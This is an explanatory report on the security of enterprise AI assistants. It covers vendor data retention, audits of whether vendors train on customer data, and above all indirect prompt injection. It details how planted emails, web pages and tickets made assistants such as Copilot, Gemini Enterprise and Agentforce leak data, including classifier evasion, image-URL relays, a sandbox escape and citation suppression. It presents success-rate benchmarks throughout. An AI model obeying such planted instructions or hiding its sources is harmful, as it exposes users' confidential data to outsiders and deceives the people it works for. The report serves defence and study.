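| Uploaded files | Until deletion or a set expiry date | Until deletion or a set expiry date |
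| Content flagged as possible misuse | Longer than 30 days if reasonably necessary to prevent harm | Up to 2 years |

Some customers can get *zero data retention*, under which the supplier doesn't store questions and answers after responding. OpenAI's version excludes uploaded files and the search indexes it hosts, which hold the most company data in a connected assistant. Anthropic's version excludes files and its MCP connector, but the API doesn't block customers from using them, so a developer who adds either one can put data outside the arrangement without getting an error message. Neither supplier's terms bind the outside services that connectors send data to.

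Since June 2026, Anthropic has also required 30 days' retention for its most capable models, including when customers reach them through another company's cloud. Anthropic argues in *Data retention practices for Covered Models* that some misuse is visible only across many requests, such as hundreds of slight variations on a forbidden question. By default its staff can't read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can read them in limited circumstances, such as when an automated system flags possible harm, and a log records each access.

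OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews another approach. Automated systems would look for patterns across requests while the content stayed on the customer's infrastructure, or on OpenAI's, encrypted with keys that only the customer controlled. OpenAI would receive a short signal about the type of risk. A thief could then take less from OpenAI. However, the company's API terms let it withdraw zero retention from particular customers for particular models, with written notice, and in some of those cases its staff may read flagged content.

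### Why customers can't easily check

A customer can see the supplier's answers but not its disks or training runs, so it can't tell whether the supplier has deleted its data or kept it. Contracts and independent audits give the supplier reasons to handle data properly, but they don't let the customer trace a particular document through the supplier's systems.

Chen, Yuan and Kairouz (2026), all at Google, itself a supplier, tried in *Behavioral Canaries* to detect from a model's behaviour whether a supplier had broken a promise not to train on customers' documents. They studied *reinforcement learning*, in which a model learns from ratings of its answers. This tends to change a model's style without teaching it exact text, so looking for memorised sentences reveals little. When the researchers planted random text in documents and looked for it afterwards, they detected the training barely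 better than chance.

Their own method plants a habit instead. The auditor puts a rare marker in some documents, asks the assistant to use an odd pattern (a string of emojis, for example) whenever the marker appears, and rates the answers highly when it does. If the supplier later trains on those exchanges with the documents included, the model should become slightly more likely to produce the pattern when it sees the marker. The auditor measures this with documents kept out of training:

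$$s = \mathbb{E}\left[\log p(m \mid d_{\text{marked}}, q, y) - \log p(m \mid d, q, y)\right]$$

Here $m$ is the odd pattern, $d$ is a document, $q$ is the question, $y$ is the answer up to the point where the pattern would appear, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over many documents. A positive $s$ suggests that the supplier trained on the documents. The average effect was tiny. In the question-answering test it was about 0.08, which makes the pattern roughly 8% more likely.

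For each of two tasks, the researchers trained 50 models with the documents and 50 without. They set the test so that it would wrongly flag 10% of the models trained without the documents. Among the models trained with them, it flagged 67% in question answering and 60% in meeting summaries. The 67% figure is quite uncertain, with an interval from 33% to 77%.

Even at these rates, an alarm would be weak evidence against a supplier with a good reputation. If one supplier in 20 trained on customers' documents, only about 26% of alarms would be correct at the 67% and 10% rates. The planted examples made up 1% of the training data in the tests, and the signal disappeared below 0.1%. Chen and colleagues estimate that 1% means hundreds to somewhat over a thousand exchanges. A determined auditor could produce that many, but a supplier's filters might remove many of them. The tests used small models,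 and the method works best when the supplier reveals the probabilities behind each word, which not all suppliers do.

The study also doesn't test exactly what business customers want to know. Its "compliant" models were still trained on questions and answers, but without the documents. A supplier that trained on business chats this way would pass the test while breaking a promise not to train on them, and the answers could themselves quote confidential documents. The method can't detect whether data is kept too long or read without authorisation.

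### When the supplier fine-tunes the model

With retrieval, the supplier receives a few passages for each question, whereas fine-tuning through a supplier requires uploading the whole training set, including documents that users might never ask about. OpenAI keeps data from fine-tuning jobs until the customer deletes it, and its zero-retention option doesn't cover this data.

A customer that fine-tunes a model also has to guard that model, which may have memorised some of the training text and will keep it even after the customer deletes the files. A thief who steals a key to the tuned model can query a model trained on company documents, whereas a key to an unmodified model mainly lets the thief run up a bill, unless it also opens stored files. However, retrieval loses much of its advantage over fine-tuning if the supplier hosts the search index, because the supplier then holds the whole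 document collection.

### Limiting what a thief can take

The most useful change is to give connectors less access. Sophos (2025), a security company, used Drift without connecting it directly to Salesforce, which greatly reduced the risk to its customer data. Its Secureworks business had shut down Drift in April, months before the thefts. The drawbacks of narrow access are that an assistant can't answer questions about records it can't reach, and someone has to review the connections regularly.

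Short-lived access tokens help only if the refresh tokens also expire, or if renewing access requires something the thief doesn't have. Otherwise the thief can use a stolen refresh token to get another access token. Larsen and colleagues recommend limiting session length in Salesforce, but strict limits make people sign in more often and can interrupt overnight jobs. A company can also accept a connector's tokens only from the supplier's known internet addresses. Genuine Drift traffic came from a fixed list of addresses, which included none of the attack addresses that investigators published, so this rule would probably have blocked those connections. It might not stop an intruder working from inside the supplier's own systems, and it can break the connector when the supplier changes addresses.

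Short retention limits how much a thief can take. CodeWall put Lilli's use at over 500,000 prompts a month. If each prompt got one answer, a 30-day limit would have left roughly a million messages in the database instead of 46.5 million. However, users lose old work, and OpenAI warns that a shorter history gives ChatGPT fewer past chats to refer to. Short retention can also make a break-in harder to investigate. After the Drift theft, companies needed their Salesforce logs to find out what the thieves had taken, so it makes sense to keep records of who accessed which data longer than the conversations.

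Self-hosting means running a model with published weights on the company's own servers and keeping the index and logs there too. No model supplier then receives the passages, so supplier retention terms no longer matter. The company has to pay for the machines and staff, and may have to accept a weaker model than the best that suppliers offer. It also takes on security work that a supplier would otherwise do. Lilli's exposed database belonged to a system McKinsey had built for itself, and according to CodeWall, McKinsey's own scanners had missed the flaw for over two years.

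## Indirect prompt injection: instructions hidden in documents and emails

Bob, the outsider, has no login or stolen tokens. He can only send Alice email, but he can write anything in it, and her assistant will read it. Suppose he includes a paragraph telling any AI system that handles the message to look up the project's revenue and mention it in the reply. If the assistant does this, Bob has carried out an indirect prompt injection.

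Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, gave the first full account of the attack. They planted text where an application was likely to retrieve it, so the attacker never needed access to the application. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker was the person typing to the model. They demonstrated the attack on Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools and their own test applications. With planted text, an attacker could steal data, spread the attack from system to system like a worm, and control whether and how an application called other software.

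Ordinary people, not just criminals, can carry out this attack. For example, if a recruiter uses a model to score CVs, an applicant might hide a line in theirs telling the model to approve it for interview.

### How it differs from a jailbreak and from phishing

In a jailbreak, the user types the hostile text, usually to get something that the model's maker or the company forbids. If Carol jailbreaks the assistant, she still gets only what her own account can open, provided the software filters documents by her permissions before the search. In an indirect prompt injection, text that Bob hid in a document or email takes effect in Alice's session, with Alice's access, although she has broken no rule.

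Phishing works only if Alice believes the email and then clicks a link or types a password, so her suspicion is a safeguard. An injection doesn't need to convince her. It can be written in white text on a white background, which she can't see but the software still passes to the model. The two attacks can also be combined, because an assistant that follows planted instructions may send phishing links to Alice's colleagues from her real address.

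### Why the SQL comparison misleads

Prompt injection looks like SQL injection, the flaw in McKinsey's Lilli that let outsiders' text become part of a database command. In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that this comparison is dangerous because SQL injection has a complete fix and prompt injection doesn't.

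The fix for SQL injection is a *parameterised query*. The program sends the command with a blank where the visitor's text should go, and sends the text separately. The database treats the text only as a value to look up, whatever it contains, so the fix also works against attacks nobody has invented yet.

A model has no equivalent of the blank. It performs one operation, which is to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the tokens before it:

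$$p_\theta(t_{n+1} \mid t_1, t_2, \dots, t_n)$$

The company's standing instructions, Alice's request and Bob's email are all in $t_1$ to $t_n$, and nothing in the calculation prevents the model from following instructions in Bob's email. Training and labelling can make this more or less likely but can't rule it out. The model also can't simply ignore every request in an email, because if Bob asks to move the meeting to Thursday, a good reply has to take that into account.

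David C concludes that developers may never eliminate prompt injection the way they can eliminate SQL injection, and that companies should reduce its likelihood and the damage it can do. OpenAI conceded much the same that month, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. This argument is about whether prevention can be guaranteed, and it offers little evidence of how often attacks succeed. A model that followed one planted instruction in a million might be safe enough to sort newsletters, but perhaps not to approve payments.

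### The confused deputy

A *confused deputy* is a program that someone tricks into using its own authority on their behalf. Bob can't open Alice's mailbox, but her assistant can. When the assistant follows Bob's instruction, it requests the revenue message from the mail service using Alice's credentials. The request succeeds because the credentials are valid and the access control list allows Alice to read the message. Neither check detects that the request originated with Bob.

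Engineers can fix this problem in ordinary software, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" because no one can make a model reliably keep track of whose request it is carrying out. He advises designers to assume the worst case, that an attacker can directly use every tool the assistant has.

### Two emails with the same words

In an example from Bhatt and colleagues, Alice's manager and Bob both ask for the revenue figure by email, in the same words. Both emails contain an instruction from someone other than the user, in content the assistant will read. Under a literal reading of the definition of indirect prompt injection, the manager's routine request would therefore count as an attack.

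The manager is entitled to the figure and Bob isn't, but a filter that examines only the text has to treat the two emails alike. If $b$ is the probability that it blocks the request, then

$$P(\text{block} \mid \text{Bob}) = P(\text{block} \mid \text{manager}) = b$$

A filter that catches Bob more often will also block the manager more often, and more training can't help because their texts are the same. Many real attacks contain suspicious wording that a filter can detect, but Bob doesn't need such wording if a polite question works.

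The software therefore has to check the sender as well. David C recommends that while a model processes text from someone, its privileges drop to that person's, a rule that came out of an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. With Bob's email in the context window, the assistant could use only what Bob may see, so it could not include the revenue, though it could if the email came from the manager. Bhatt and colleagues' check on every participant sets a similar limit on retrieved passages, but the privilege rule also covers tools.

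The rule still depends on knowing who wrote the email. An attacker who forges the manager's address, or breaks into the manager's account, gets the manager's privileges. The rule also makes the assistant less useful. For example, the assistant can't check Alice's calendar to tell Bob when she is free, because Bob can't open it. If the context window holds text from several people, a strict reading of the rule limits the assistant to what all of them may see, which could be almost nothing.

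### Getting planted text retrieved

When Alice asks for a reply to Bob, the software puts his email in the context window automatically. Bob has a harder task if he wants to influence her answers to other questions, such as how to claim travel expenses. His email must then compete with everything else in the index. Mu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, a review of 152 papers, separate the conditions for retrieving planted text from those for its influencing the answer. For an injection, the chance of success is

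$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{retrieved}) \times P(\text{followed} \mid \text{retrieved})$$

Many experiments measured only the second factor. They put the hostile text straight into the context window, or had the user ask about the latest email and made sure it was the attacker's. Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) also measured the first factor in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*. They used 11 public collections designed for testing search systems, with sizes from about 26,000 to 8.8 million documents. For each of 100 questions per collection, they planted one hostile text and recorded whether it ranked among the five passages closest to the question.

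Without special preparation, it never did, probably because a paragraph of commands to an AI system has little in common with a question about expenses.

Their solution was to put a short string, typically ten tokens, in front of the hostile text. The string's only purpose is to move the whole text's vector towards the question's. If $q$ is the question, $x$ the string, $D$ the hostile text and $E$ the embedding model, the attack needs

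$$\text{sim}\big(E(q),\, E(x \,\|\, D)\big) > s_5$$

where $\|$ means that one text follows the other and $s_5$ is the score of the fifth-closest genuine passage. An automated search finds $x$ by trying many strings, keeping the best and generating more like them. It needs no access to the company's documents or to the embedding model's internals, only the ability to submit text and get vectors back, which suppliers sell to anyone. Preparing one string cost $0.21 with OpenAI's embedding model and at most $0.76 with the others tested.

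On seven collections, strings of five to ten tokens brought the planted text into the top five results almost every time. Two harder collections needed about 15 tokens, and the planted text typically reached the top five more than 80% of the time. The best earlier method for an attacker without inside access, copying the question in front of the hostile text, succeeded only about 20% of the time on one of the harder collections.

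The attack was less likely to succeed when genuine documents closely matched the question, while the total number of documents made no clear difference. In one medical collection, the fifth-closest genuine passage had an average similarity to the question of about 0.64, and the attack always succeeded. In a large collection of web passages, that score averaged 0.75 for questions where the attack worked and 0.82 where it failed. A company is therefore most exposed on subjects where it has few good documents of its own.

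The attacker has to guess the question but not its exact wording, because rephrasing it lowered the success rate by less than ten percentage points on most collections. Guessing the embedding model is harder. Strings prepared for one small open model reached the top five only 10% of the time with OpenAI's embedding model. Strings prepared for OpenAI's model transferred better, averaging 74% across the eight models tested.

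Chang and colleagues tested only vector search. Mu and colleagues report that *hybrid search*, which combines vectors with keyword methods, is now the mainstream approach, and many systems also use a second model to re-rank the results. Keyword matching or re-ranking might rank a string of odd tokens lower. But one version of the attack also includes the question itself, which a keyword search would presumably match.

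Few researchers have worked on stopping planted text before a search retrieves it. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that 42 of 64 attack studies tampered with stored material before the search ran, but only 4 of 56 defence studies acted mainly at that stage.

To test both factors together, Chang and colleagues gave assistants a mailbox from the Enron email collection and planted one hostile email for each of ten ordinary questions. They ran every test five times. The table shows how often the attack succeeded when the email contained both the optimised string and the question.

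| What the email told the assistant to do | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Give an answer the attacker chose | 16% | 4% |
| Send an email containing a phishing link | 84% | 74% |
| Send a phishing link to every contact | 98% | 84% |
| Run the attacker's code (one agent) | 2% | 22% |
| Run the attacker's code (several agents working together) | 80% | 36% |

The software retrieved the planted email in nearly every run, so the differences come almost entirely from what happened afterwards. GPT-4o rarely ran obviously hostile code but readily sent emails, which looked like ordinary office work. The paper's headline figure, an 80% success rate for stealing the keys that log a user in to other computers, applies only when several agents share the task. Chang and colleagues suggest that this is because the agent running the code received it from another agent and never saw the email it came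 from. Both models are old, and each percentage is based on only about 50 runs.

### One web page against 28 models

*Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration* (Rall, Bauer and colleagues, October 2025) compared 28 models on the second factor alone. Each model ran an assistant that could fetch web pages and search a company knowledge base containing a secret about an invented Project Alpha. The user asked for a summary of a blog post. The post contained instructions, in white text on a white background, to look up the secret and use the same web tool to send it in a request to the attacker's server.

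The researchers tried each of 89 attack templates in 12 forms, including the original, a Hindi translation and several encodings, for a total of 1,068 attempts per model. Selected results follow, with the number of parameters (weights) as a rough measure of each model's size.

| Model | Parameters | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | Not listed | 72.4% |
| Qwen3 235B | 235 billion | 28.3% |
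| Llama 4 Maverick | 402 billion | 10.1% |
| Hermes 4 70B | 71 billion | 6.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 685 billion | 1.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 8 billion | 0.3% |
| Hermes 4 405B | 406 billion | 0.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 117 billion | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Not listed | 0.0% |

Rall and colleagues found no clear link between model size and the attack's success rate. Models from the same maker tended to have similar results, which suggests that the differences come from training. They credit OpenAI's low rates to training on examples of conflicting instructions, which teach the model to prioritize instructions from the developer and user over anything a tool returns. Some low rates may instead reflect limited ability, because the attack required several steps in order and a weak model could have tried to follow the instructions but failed to complete them.

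Disguising the attack mostly made it less effective. The original templates succeeded more than 12% of the time across all the models, while binary code and emoji substitutions made the instructions too hard to follow. Surprisingly, several of the best templates still worked even though they had been public since at least 2023 and model makers could easily have included them in training.

The researchers helped the attacker by sending the assistant straight to the malicious page, but they also made the test easier for the models by trying each attack only once and not adjusting it after a failure. A score of 0.0% therefore means only that this fixed set of attacks didn't work.

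### What newer tests show

Human attackers can adjust their approach. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan, in which 464 participants competed for a $40,000 prize pool and made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. To succeed, an attack had to produce the harmful action and, in nearly all scenarios, leave no sign of it in the assistant's reply. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

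Participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Bob would know much less, so the paper treats its rates as an upper bound for attacks that get a single turn. But the averages also include thousands of failed experiments by people who were still learning, and they greatly understate the danger of attacks that beat the strongest model, Opus 4.5. The 44 attacks that had worked on it succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models. Staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta co-wrote the paper, but some of their own models did poorly, which suggests that their affiliations didn't shape the findings much.

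Gray Swan has kept repeating the competition, with rounds up to August 2026 according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). It also helped build the benchmark that Anthropic used in July for the system card of Claude Opus 5. (A system card is a maker's report on a model's tests and risks.) TechFeed describes 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, which replaced an older test that Claude models had almost stopped failing. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the probability that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts:

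| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |

These are Anthropic's figures for its own and its competitors' models, on a test it helped develop. The gap is large enough that it is probably real, but its exact size is less certain. OpenAI's own results are broadly consistent with these figures. The GPT-5.6 system card shows a low failure rate for attacks in the chat and a higher one for attacks through tools and outside content, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026).

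The number of attempts matters because Bob can send more than one email. If each attempt succeeded independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts would be

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

In an earlier Gray Swan test that used strong attacks, a single attempt against Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time. If attempts were independent, the success rate would be 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports measured rates of 33.6% and 63%. Attempts are therefore not independent, presumably because some situations are much harder to attack than others. Repeated attempts still improve an attacker's chances, as does sending one attack to many people. Even at Opus 5's single-attempt rate of 0.2%, an email that reached the assistants of 5,000 employees would be expected to succeed about ten times.

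Attack success also depends heavily on the assistant's task. Single attempts against Opus 4.8 succeeded only 0.5% of the time on the new benchmark. But VentureBeat reports a success rate of 7.03% for an automated attacker in a coding test, which safeguards around the model reduced to 2.09%, and about 31% for attacks in a web browser before safeguards. Opus 4.8's predecessor, Opus 4.6, resisted all 200 attempts in one coding test, but when it operated a graphical interface, attackers succeeded 78.6% of the time by the 200th attempt, or 57.1% with safeguards, according to VentureBeat.

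Anthropic reports no successful attacks on Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios, but that figure is for Anthropic's own software. A company that builds its own assistant on the same model may not get the same protection.

Independent tests have found higher attack success rates than the best system cards report. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (November 2026) planted instructions in invented compliance documents. Attacks succeeded an average of 10.7% of the time against Claude Sonnet 5, 55.8% against the much older GPT-4o, and more than 83% against three small open models. Sonnet 5 leaked data in only 2% of the exfiltration tests, so most of its failures came from attacks with other aims. GPT-4o accepted falsified information every time.

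### Whether more capable models resist better

Newer models from the same maker often resist injection better. On the July benchmark, attacks succeeded less than half as often against Opus 5 as against Opus 4.8. When Dziemian and colleagues reran their collected attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. But GPT-5.6 Sol was barely more resistant than GPT-5.5.

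A model's general capability is a poor guide to how well it resists prompt injection when comparing models from different makers. Dziemian and colleagues found a correlation of −0.31 between attack success rates and scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, but with 13 models that could easily be chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the questions, yet attacks succeeded nearly twice as often against Gemini. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on longer command-line tasks. Attack success averaged 19.6% and ranged from 3.2% to 41.9%. Its correlation with scores on a general knowledge test was −0.28, so differences in knowledge account for only about 8% of the variation between models.

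Resistance most likely comes from training aimed at this attack, which some makers have pursued harder than others. General ability can even make a model less resistant. Chang and colleagues found that models trained to follow instructions were generally easier to hijack than versions without that training, because they also followed the attacker's instructions more faithfully. People also tend to give more capable assistants longer jobs and more tools. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, attackers more often compromised the models that took more steps on ordinary tasks (a correlation of about 0.50), although longer runs by the same model were no riskier.

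Attackers also benefit from better models. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), Gemini 4 Argon was better than weaker attacking models at rewording a planted instruction so that the target didn't treat it as suspicious.

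## How stolen data leaves the company

Even if the assistant follows Bob's planted instruction and writes the revenue figure into an answer, the answer appears on Alice's screen, which Bob can't see. To get the figure, he needs an *exfiltration channel*, meaning any route by which data in the context window can reach an outsider.

### The lethal trifecta

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) warns against combining three capabilities in one assistant: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content (text or images that an attacker controls) and the ability to communicate with the outside world. Alice's assistant has all three if it can search her mailbox, read Bob's email and trigger any request to a computer outside the company.

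If the assistant can read Bob's email but none of Alice's other data, the model still receives his instruction to look up the revenue and may obey it. But it will find no revenue message, so Bob can learn only what he wrote himself.

Now suppose the assistant can search everything Alice has except text from outside the company. It can find the revenue figure again, but Bob's email never enters the context window, so he can't ask for the figure. Outsiders' text is hard to exclude, because it also arrives in forwarded messages, attachments and support tickets that colleagues have copied into their own documents. If the assistant has a long-term memory, text planted in one conversation can also return in a later one.

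In the last version, the assistant reads everything, including Bob's email, but can only show Alice plain text, which she doesn't pass on. The model may follow Bob's instruction and print the revenue figure in the middle of an answer about meeting times, which would puzzle Alice, but Bob would not receive the figure.

None of these versions relies on the model recognising an attack, so they are more reliable than a filter that usually works. But each one removes something the company wanted. Alice's assistant can't help her answer customers if it can't read outsiders' email, and it has no information about her work if it can't search her mailbox. Many assistants only answer questions and have no tool for sending anything, so removing the way out seems to sacrifice the least. However, an assistant can still have a way to send data out that its designers overlooked.

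### EchoLeak, safeguard by safeguard

In early 2025, only employees could use Copilot, and it had several safeguards against leaks. Researchers at Aim Security got past all of them with a single email. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) explains how. The researchers reported the flaw to Microsoft in January (Willison, 2025). They made it public through Fortune (2025) on 11 June, and Microsoft had fixed it by then.

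EchoLeak was a *zero-click attack*, meaning that the victim did not have to open, click or approve anything the attacker sent. Alice still had to use Copilot. The attacker's email covered many subjects she might ask about, which made Copilot's search more likely to retrieve it. If she asked an ordinary question, perhaps about parental leave, the search could return part of that email. The email contained instructions for the model to pick the most sensitive item in its context window and write it into the address of a picture. Alice's browser then tried to load the picture, and the request carried the secret out of the company.

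The first safeguard was a classifier, a program that scans incoming text to block prompt injections before they reach the model. Ravia's team addressed the injected instructions to the person receiving the email and never mentioned an AI system. A request to find a document and copy out a detail is ordinary office writing, so the classifier let it through. Ravia attributes this to a shortage of good training examples, though more examples would presumably help only against clumsier attacks.

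Copilot also removed links to outside sites from its answers. Otherwise, an attacker could have had the model put the secret into a link and hoped that Alice would click it. The code that did this recognised the usual way of writing a link in Markdown, the simple markup that models use for formatting. It missed a second way, in which the address appears separately, further down than the visible text. It missed this form for both links and pictures. This was an ordinary programming mistake that Microsoft could fix completely once it knew about it.

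The next obstacle was the browser's list of allowed image sources, part of a *content security policy*. Microsoft's list had more than two dozen entries, mostly its own services, and some of those services would fetch an outside address on request. The browser could request an image from a permitted Microsoft site, which would then contact the attacker. This bypassed what should have been the strongest safeguard, since the model has no influence over the list.

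Ravia's team first found such a relay in SharePoint, but it worked only if the victim had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. They then found one in Microsoft Teams that needed no action from the victim. The list of permitted sites worked as intended, but it controlled only where the browser could send a request, not what a permitted site did after receiving it.

The last safeguard was Copilot's list of the sources it used, where an unfamiliar email might have made Alice suspicious. But the attacker had written in the email that, for compliance reasons, nobody should refer to it, and the model left it out. An attacker can manipulate a source list that the model writes, just like the rest of the answer. The list would be harder to manipulate if software recorded every retrieved passage and displayed that record without using the model.

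The chance of an attack getting past all four safeguards can't be estimated here by multiplying their individual miss rates. That method would put the chance at one in 10,000 if each safeguard independently missed one attack in ten. But the link remover missed the second form of link every time, and the Teams relay also worked every time. An attacker with their own Copilot subscription could find such gaps by trial and error, out of the victim's sight, and then send one email that used them all. Only the model's behaviour and the search remained uncertain, and Ravia gives no success rate for either.

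Ravia proposes the term "LLM scope violation" for attacks in which untrusted text makes the model use trusted data from elsewhere in the context window. He thinks designers should treat this as the warning sign. Willison doubts that the pattern is new enough to need a name, since models have never been able to take account of where their text came from. Willison's argument is more convincing, but Ravia's description is useful because it identifies something software could check if it tracked where each passage came from. In their academic case study *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) recommend access control based on the origin of text and stricter content security policies.

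Ravia also claims that no setting or user behaviour could have prevented the attack. His company sells protection against such attacks, so it benefits if other defences seem ineffective. Still, the vulnerable parts were all inside Microsoft's service, where customers had little control over them.

### SearchLeak needed one click

*SearchLeak*, published on 15 June 2026 by Varonis, the security company that found the flaw, describes an attack on Copilot's search page for businesses. The attack used Bing as a relay. Bing was already on the list of allowed image sources that Ravia published in 2025.

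The attacker sent Alice a link to a genuine Microsoft page instead of planting a document. The link's address contained the attacker's text, just as a search page's address often contains the search terms so that people can share a search. When Alice clicked the link, Copilot treated the text as a request and carried it out with her permissions. Tools that block suspicious links were unlikely to stop this one because it led to Microsoft's own site.

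In EchoLeak, a well-trained model might have treated the hostile text with caution because it sat among retrieved passages. In SearchLeak, the text arrived as if Alice had typed it, so a model that obeyed only its user would still have carried out the attack.

The safeguard on Copilot's output then acted too late. Microsoft converted any page code in an answer to plain text so that the browser would display it instead of running it. But this happened only after the model had finished, and the browser was already showing the answer as it arrived. The browser therefore requested an image in the answer before the conversion. The request went to Bing, whose search-by-image feature fetches a picture from a given address. Bing's server then contacted the attacker's server, with the stolen text in the address.

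In its demonstration, Varonis stole only the subject line of an email. Subject lines often contain one-time login codes, and a thief who has one may be able to get into another account. Varonis says salary files, meeting notes and acquisition plans are also within reach. The search could find such material, but the published walk-through doesn't show it being extracted.

TechRadar reported in June that Microsoft had fixed the flaw earlier that month. Varonis says Microsoft rated its severity "critical", the top rating, while Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* reports that Microsoft scored it at 6.5 out of 10, or medium, because the victim had to click. The US National Vulnerability Database scored it at 7.5, treating it as needing no action from the user. The click is a modest obstacle for an attacker, because people click links to familiar sites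 all day.

### Three more ways out

Ravia's former team at Aim, now Cato AI Labs, returned to Copilot in the summer of 2026 and found three zero-click attacks, which it calls ReLeak. Simonovich (2026) published the findings in *ReLeak* on 3 December. All three attacks began as EchoLeak did, with an email that Copilot retrieved while answering an employee's normal request. Microsoft's injection classifier failed again. According to Punto Informatico's *ReLeak*, Copilot didn't carry out blunt commands from the email but followed instructions that looked like legitimate requests.

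The attacks sent data out in different ways. One used an image in the model's answer, with Bing as the relay. This was similar to the last part of SearchLeak, which Microsoft had fixed only weeks before Cato began reporting its findings. It isn't clear why a similar route still worked, because the full public record of the flaw hadn't appeared by early December.

Another attack used Copilot's ability to turn a conversation into a Word document, spreadsheet, presentation or PDF, which it saves in the employee's online storage. The planted instructions made Copilot create a file containing an outside web address, with confidential data included in the address. When Microsoft's servers processed the new file in the background, they visited the address and so sent the data out. Antipov (2026), in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* (Russian for "You don't even need to open the email"), reports that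 the data left between one and eight minutes after the conversation ended, even if the employee never opened the file.

The remaining attack used Copilot's *code sandbox*, an isolated environment where the assistant can run small programs, for example to analyse a table. Microsoft promised in its documentation that no network traffic could enter or leave the sandbox. The researchers got around this restriction, and a program in the sandbox sent the data straight to their server.

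| Attack | What the employee did | What contacted the attacker's server | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Asked an ordinary question | A Teams service | By 11 June 2025 |
| SearchLeak | Clicked one link | Bing | June 2026 |
| ReLeak, code sandbox | Asked an ordinary question | A program in the sandbox | 17 September 2026 |
| ReLeak, generated files | Asked an ordinary question | Microsoft's background file processing | 11 November 2026 |
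| ReLeak, image loading | Asked an ordinary question | Bing | 15 November 2026 |

Infosecurity Magazine reports the dates for ReLeak from Cato's timeline. Antipov adds that Cato notified Microsoft between 29 July and 20 August. The sandbox fix therefore took four to seven weeks, and the other two fixes took about three months or a little longer. During that time customers couldn't have known that the routes were open.

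The employee's browser did not contact the attacker directly in any of the five cases. The file and sandbox attacks did not involve the browser at all, so even a perfect list of allowed image sources would not have stopped them. A list of permitted destinations has to cover every component that can make a request on the assistant's behalf, including those that run after the conversation ends, and each new feature may add another. Varonis similarly warns that data could leave through any site on an image list that fetches addresses supplied by users.

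Cato found the flaws with help from other AI agents, which wrote test prompts, studied Copilot's refusals and adjusted the next attempt. Attackers could do the same, so the number of failed attempts needed to find a gap matters less than when a person had to make each one. The researchers didn't run all three attacks together or confirm whether the sandbox flaw affected the custom agents that companies build with Microsoft's tools.

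Cato, which sells security products for AI systems and has an interest in saying so, concludes that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. The criticism is fair for the first stage of the attack, since an outsider's email could still direct the assistant more than a year later. It is less fair for the routes data takes out of the company, because Microsoft closed the ones it knew about, although new features created others.

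### The same pattern at Google, Salesforce and Atlassian

Google's Gemini Enterprise had the same weakness. Noma Security, another company that sells AI protection, announced the flaw in December 2025 and named it GeminiJack. An attacker could share a document, send an email or create a calendar invitation containing hidden instructions. When an employee later ran a normal search, Gemini could retrieve those instructions, search the employee's other Google data and put the results in an image address. As in EchoLeak, the browser then sent the data when it loaded the image. According to Noma, Google separated Gemini Enterprise from Vertex AI Search, a related product, and changed how both interact with their retrieval systems.

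Noma had disclosed a similar problem in Salesforce's Agentforce, called ForcedLeak, in September 2025. An attacker could put instructions in the description field of a public web form that potential customers use to send their details to a company's sales team. The instructions stayed in the customer database until an employee asked the assistant about the new enquiry. Salesforce had a list of permitted sites, but one of the domains on it had expired. Noma bought it for about $5, which gave it an approved destination for stolen data. Salesforce said it had released patches that stop Agentforce from sending output to untrusted addresses, and it took back control of the expired domain.

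This failure happened because the list was out of date, not because a permitted service acted as a relay, as at Microsoft. Anyone with a few dollars could have taken over one of the list's entries. A company that builds its own assistant could easily make the same mistake, since a list that was correct when it was written can become unsafe without anyone editing it.

In June 2025, Cato researchers showed how an outsider could steal data from a company that uses Atlassian's Jira Service Management by submitting a support ticket containing instructions. In their demonstration, a support engineer asked an AI model to deal with the ticket through Atlassian's MCP server, which connects assistants to Atlassian products and now carries the Rovo name. The model read internal information with the engineer's permissions and wrote it into the ticket as a reply. The outsider could then read it by opening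 their own ticket, so the data could leave the company without an image or an outside address.

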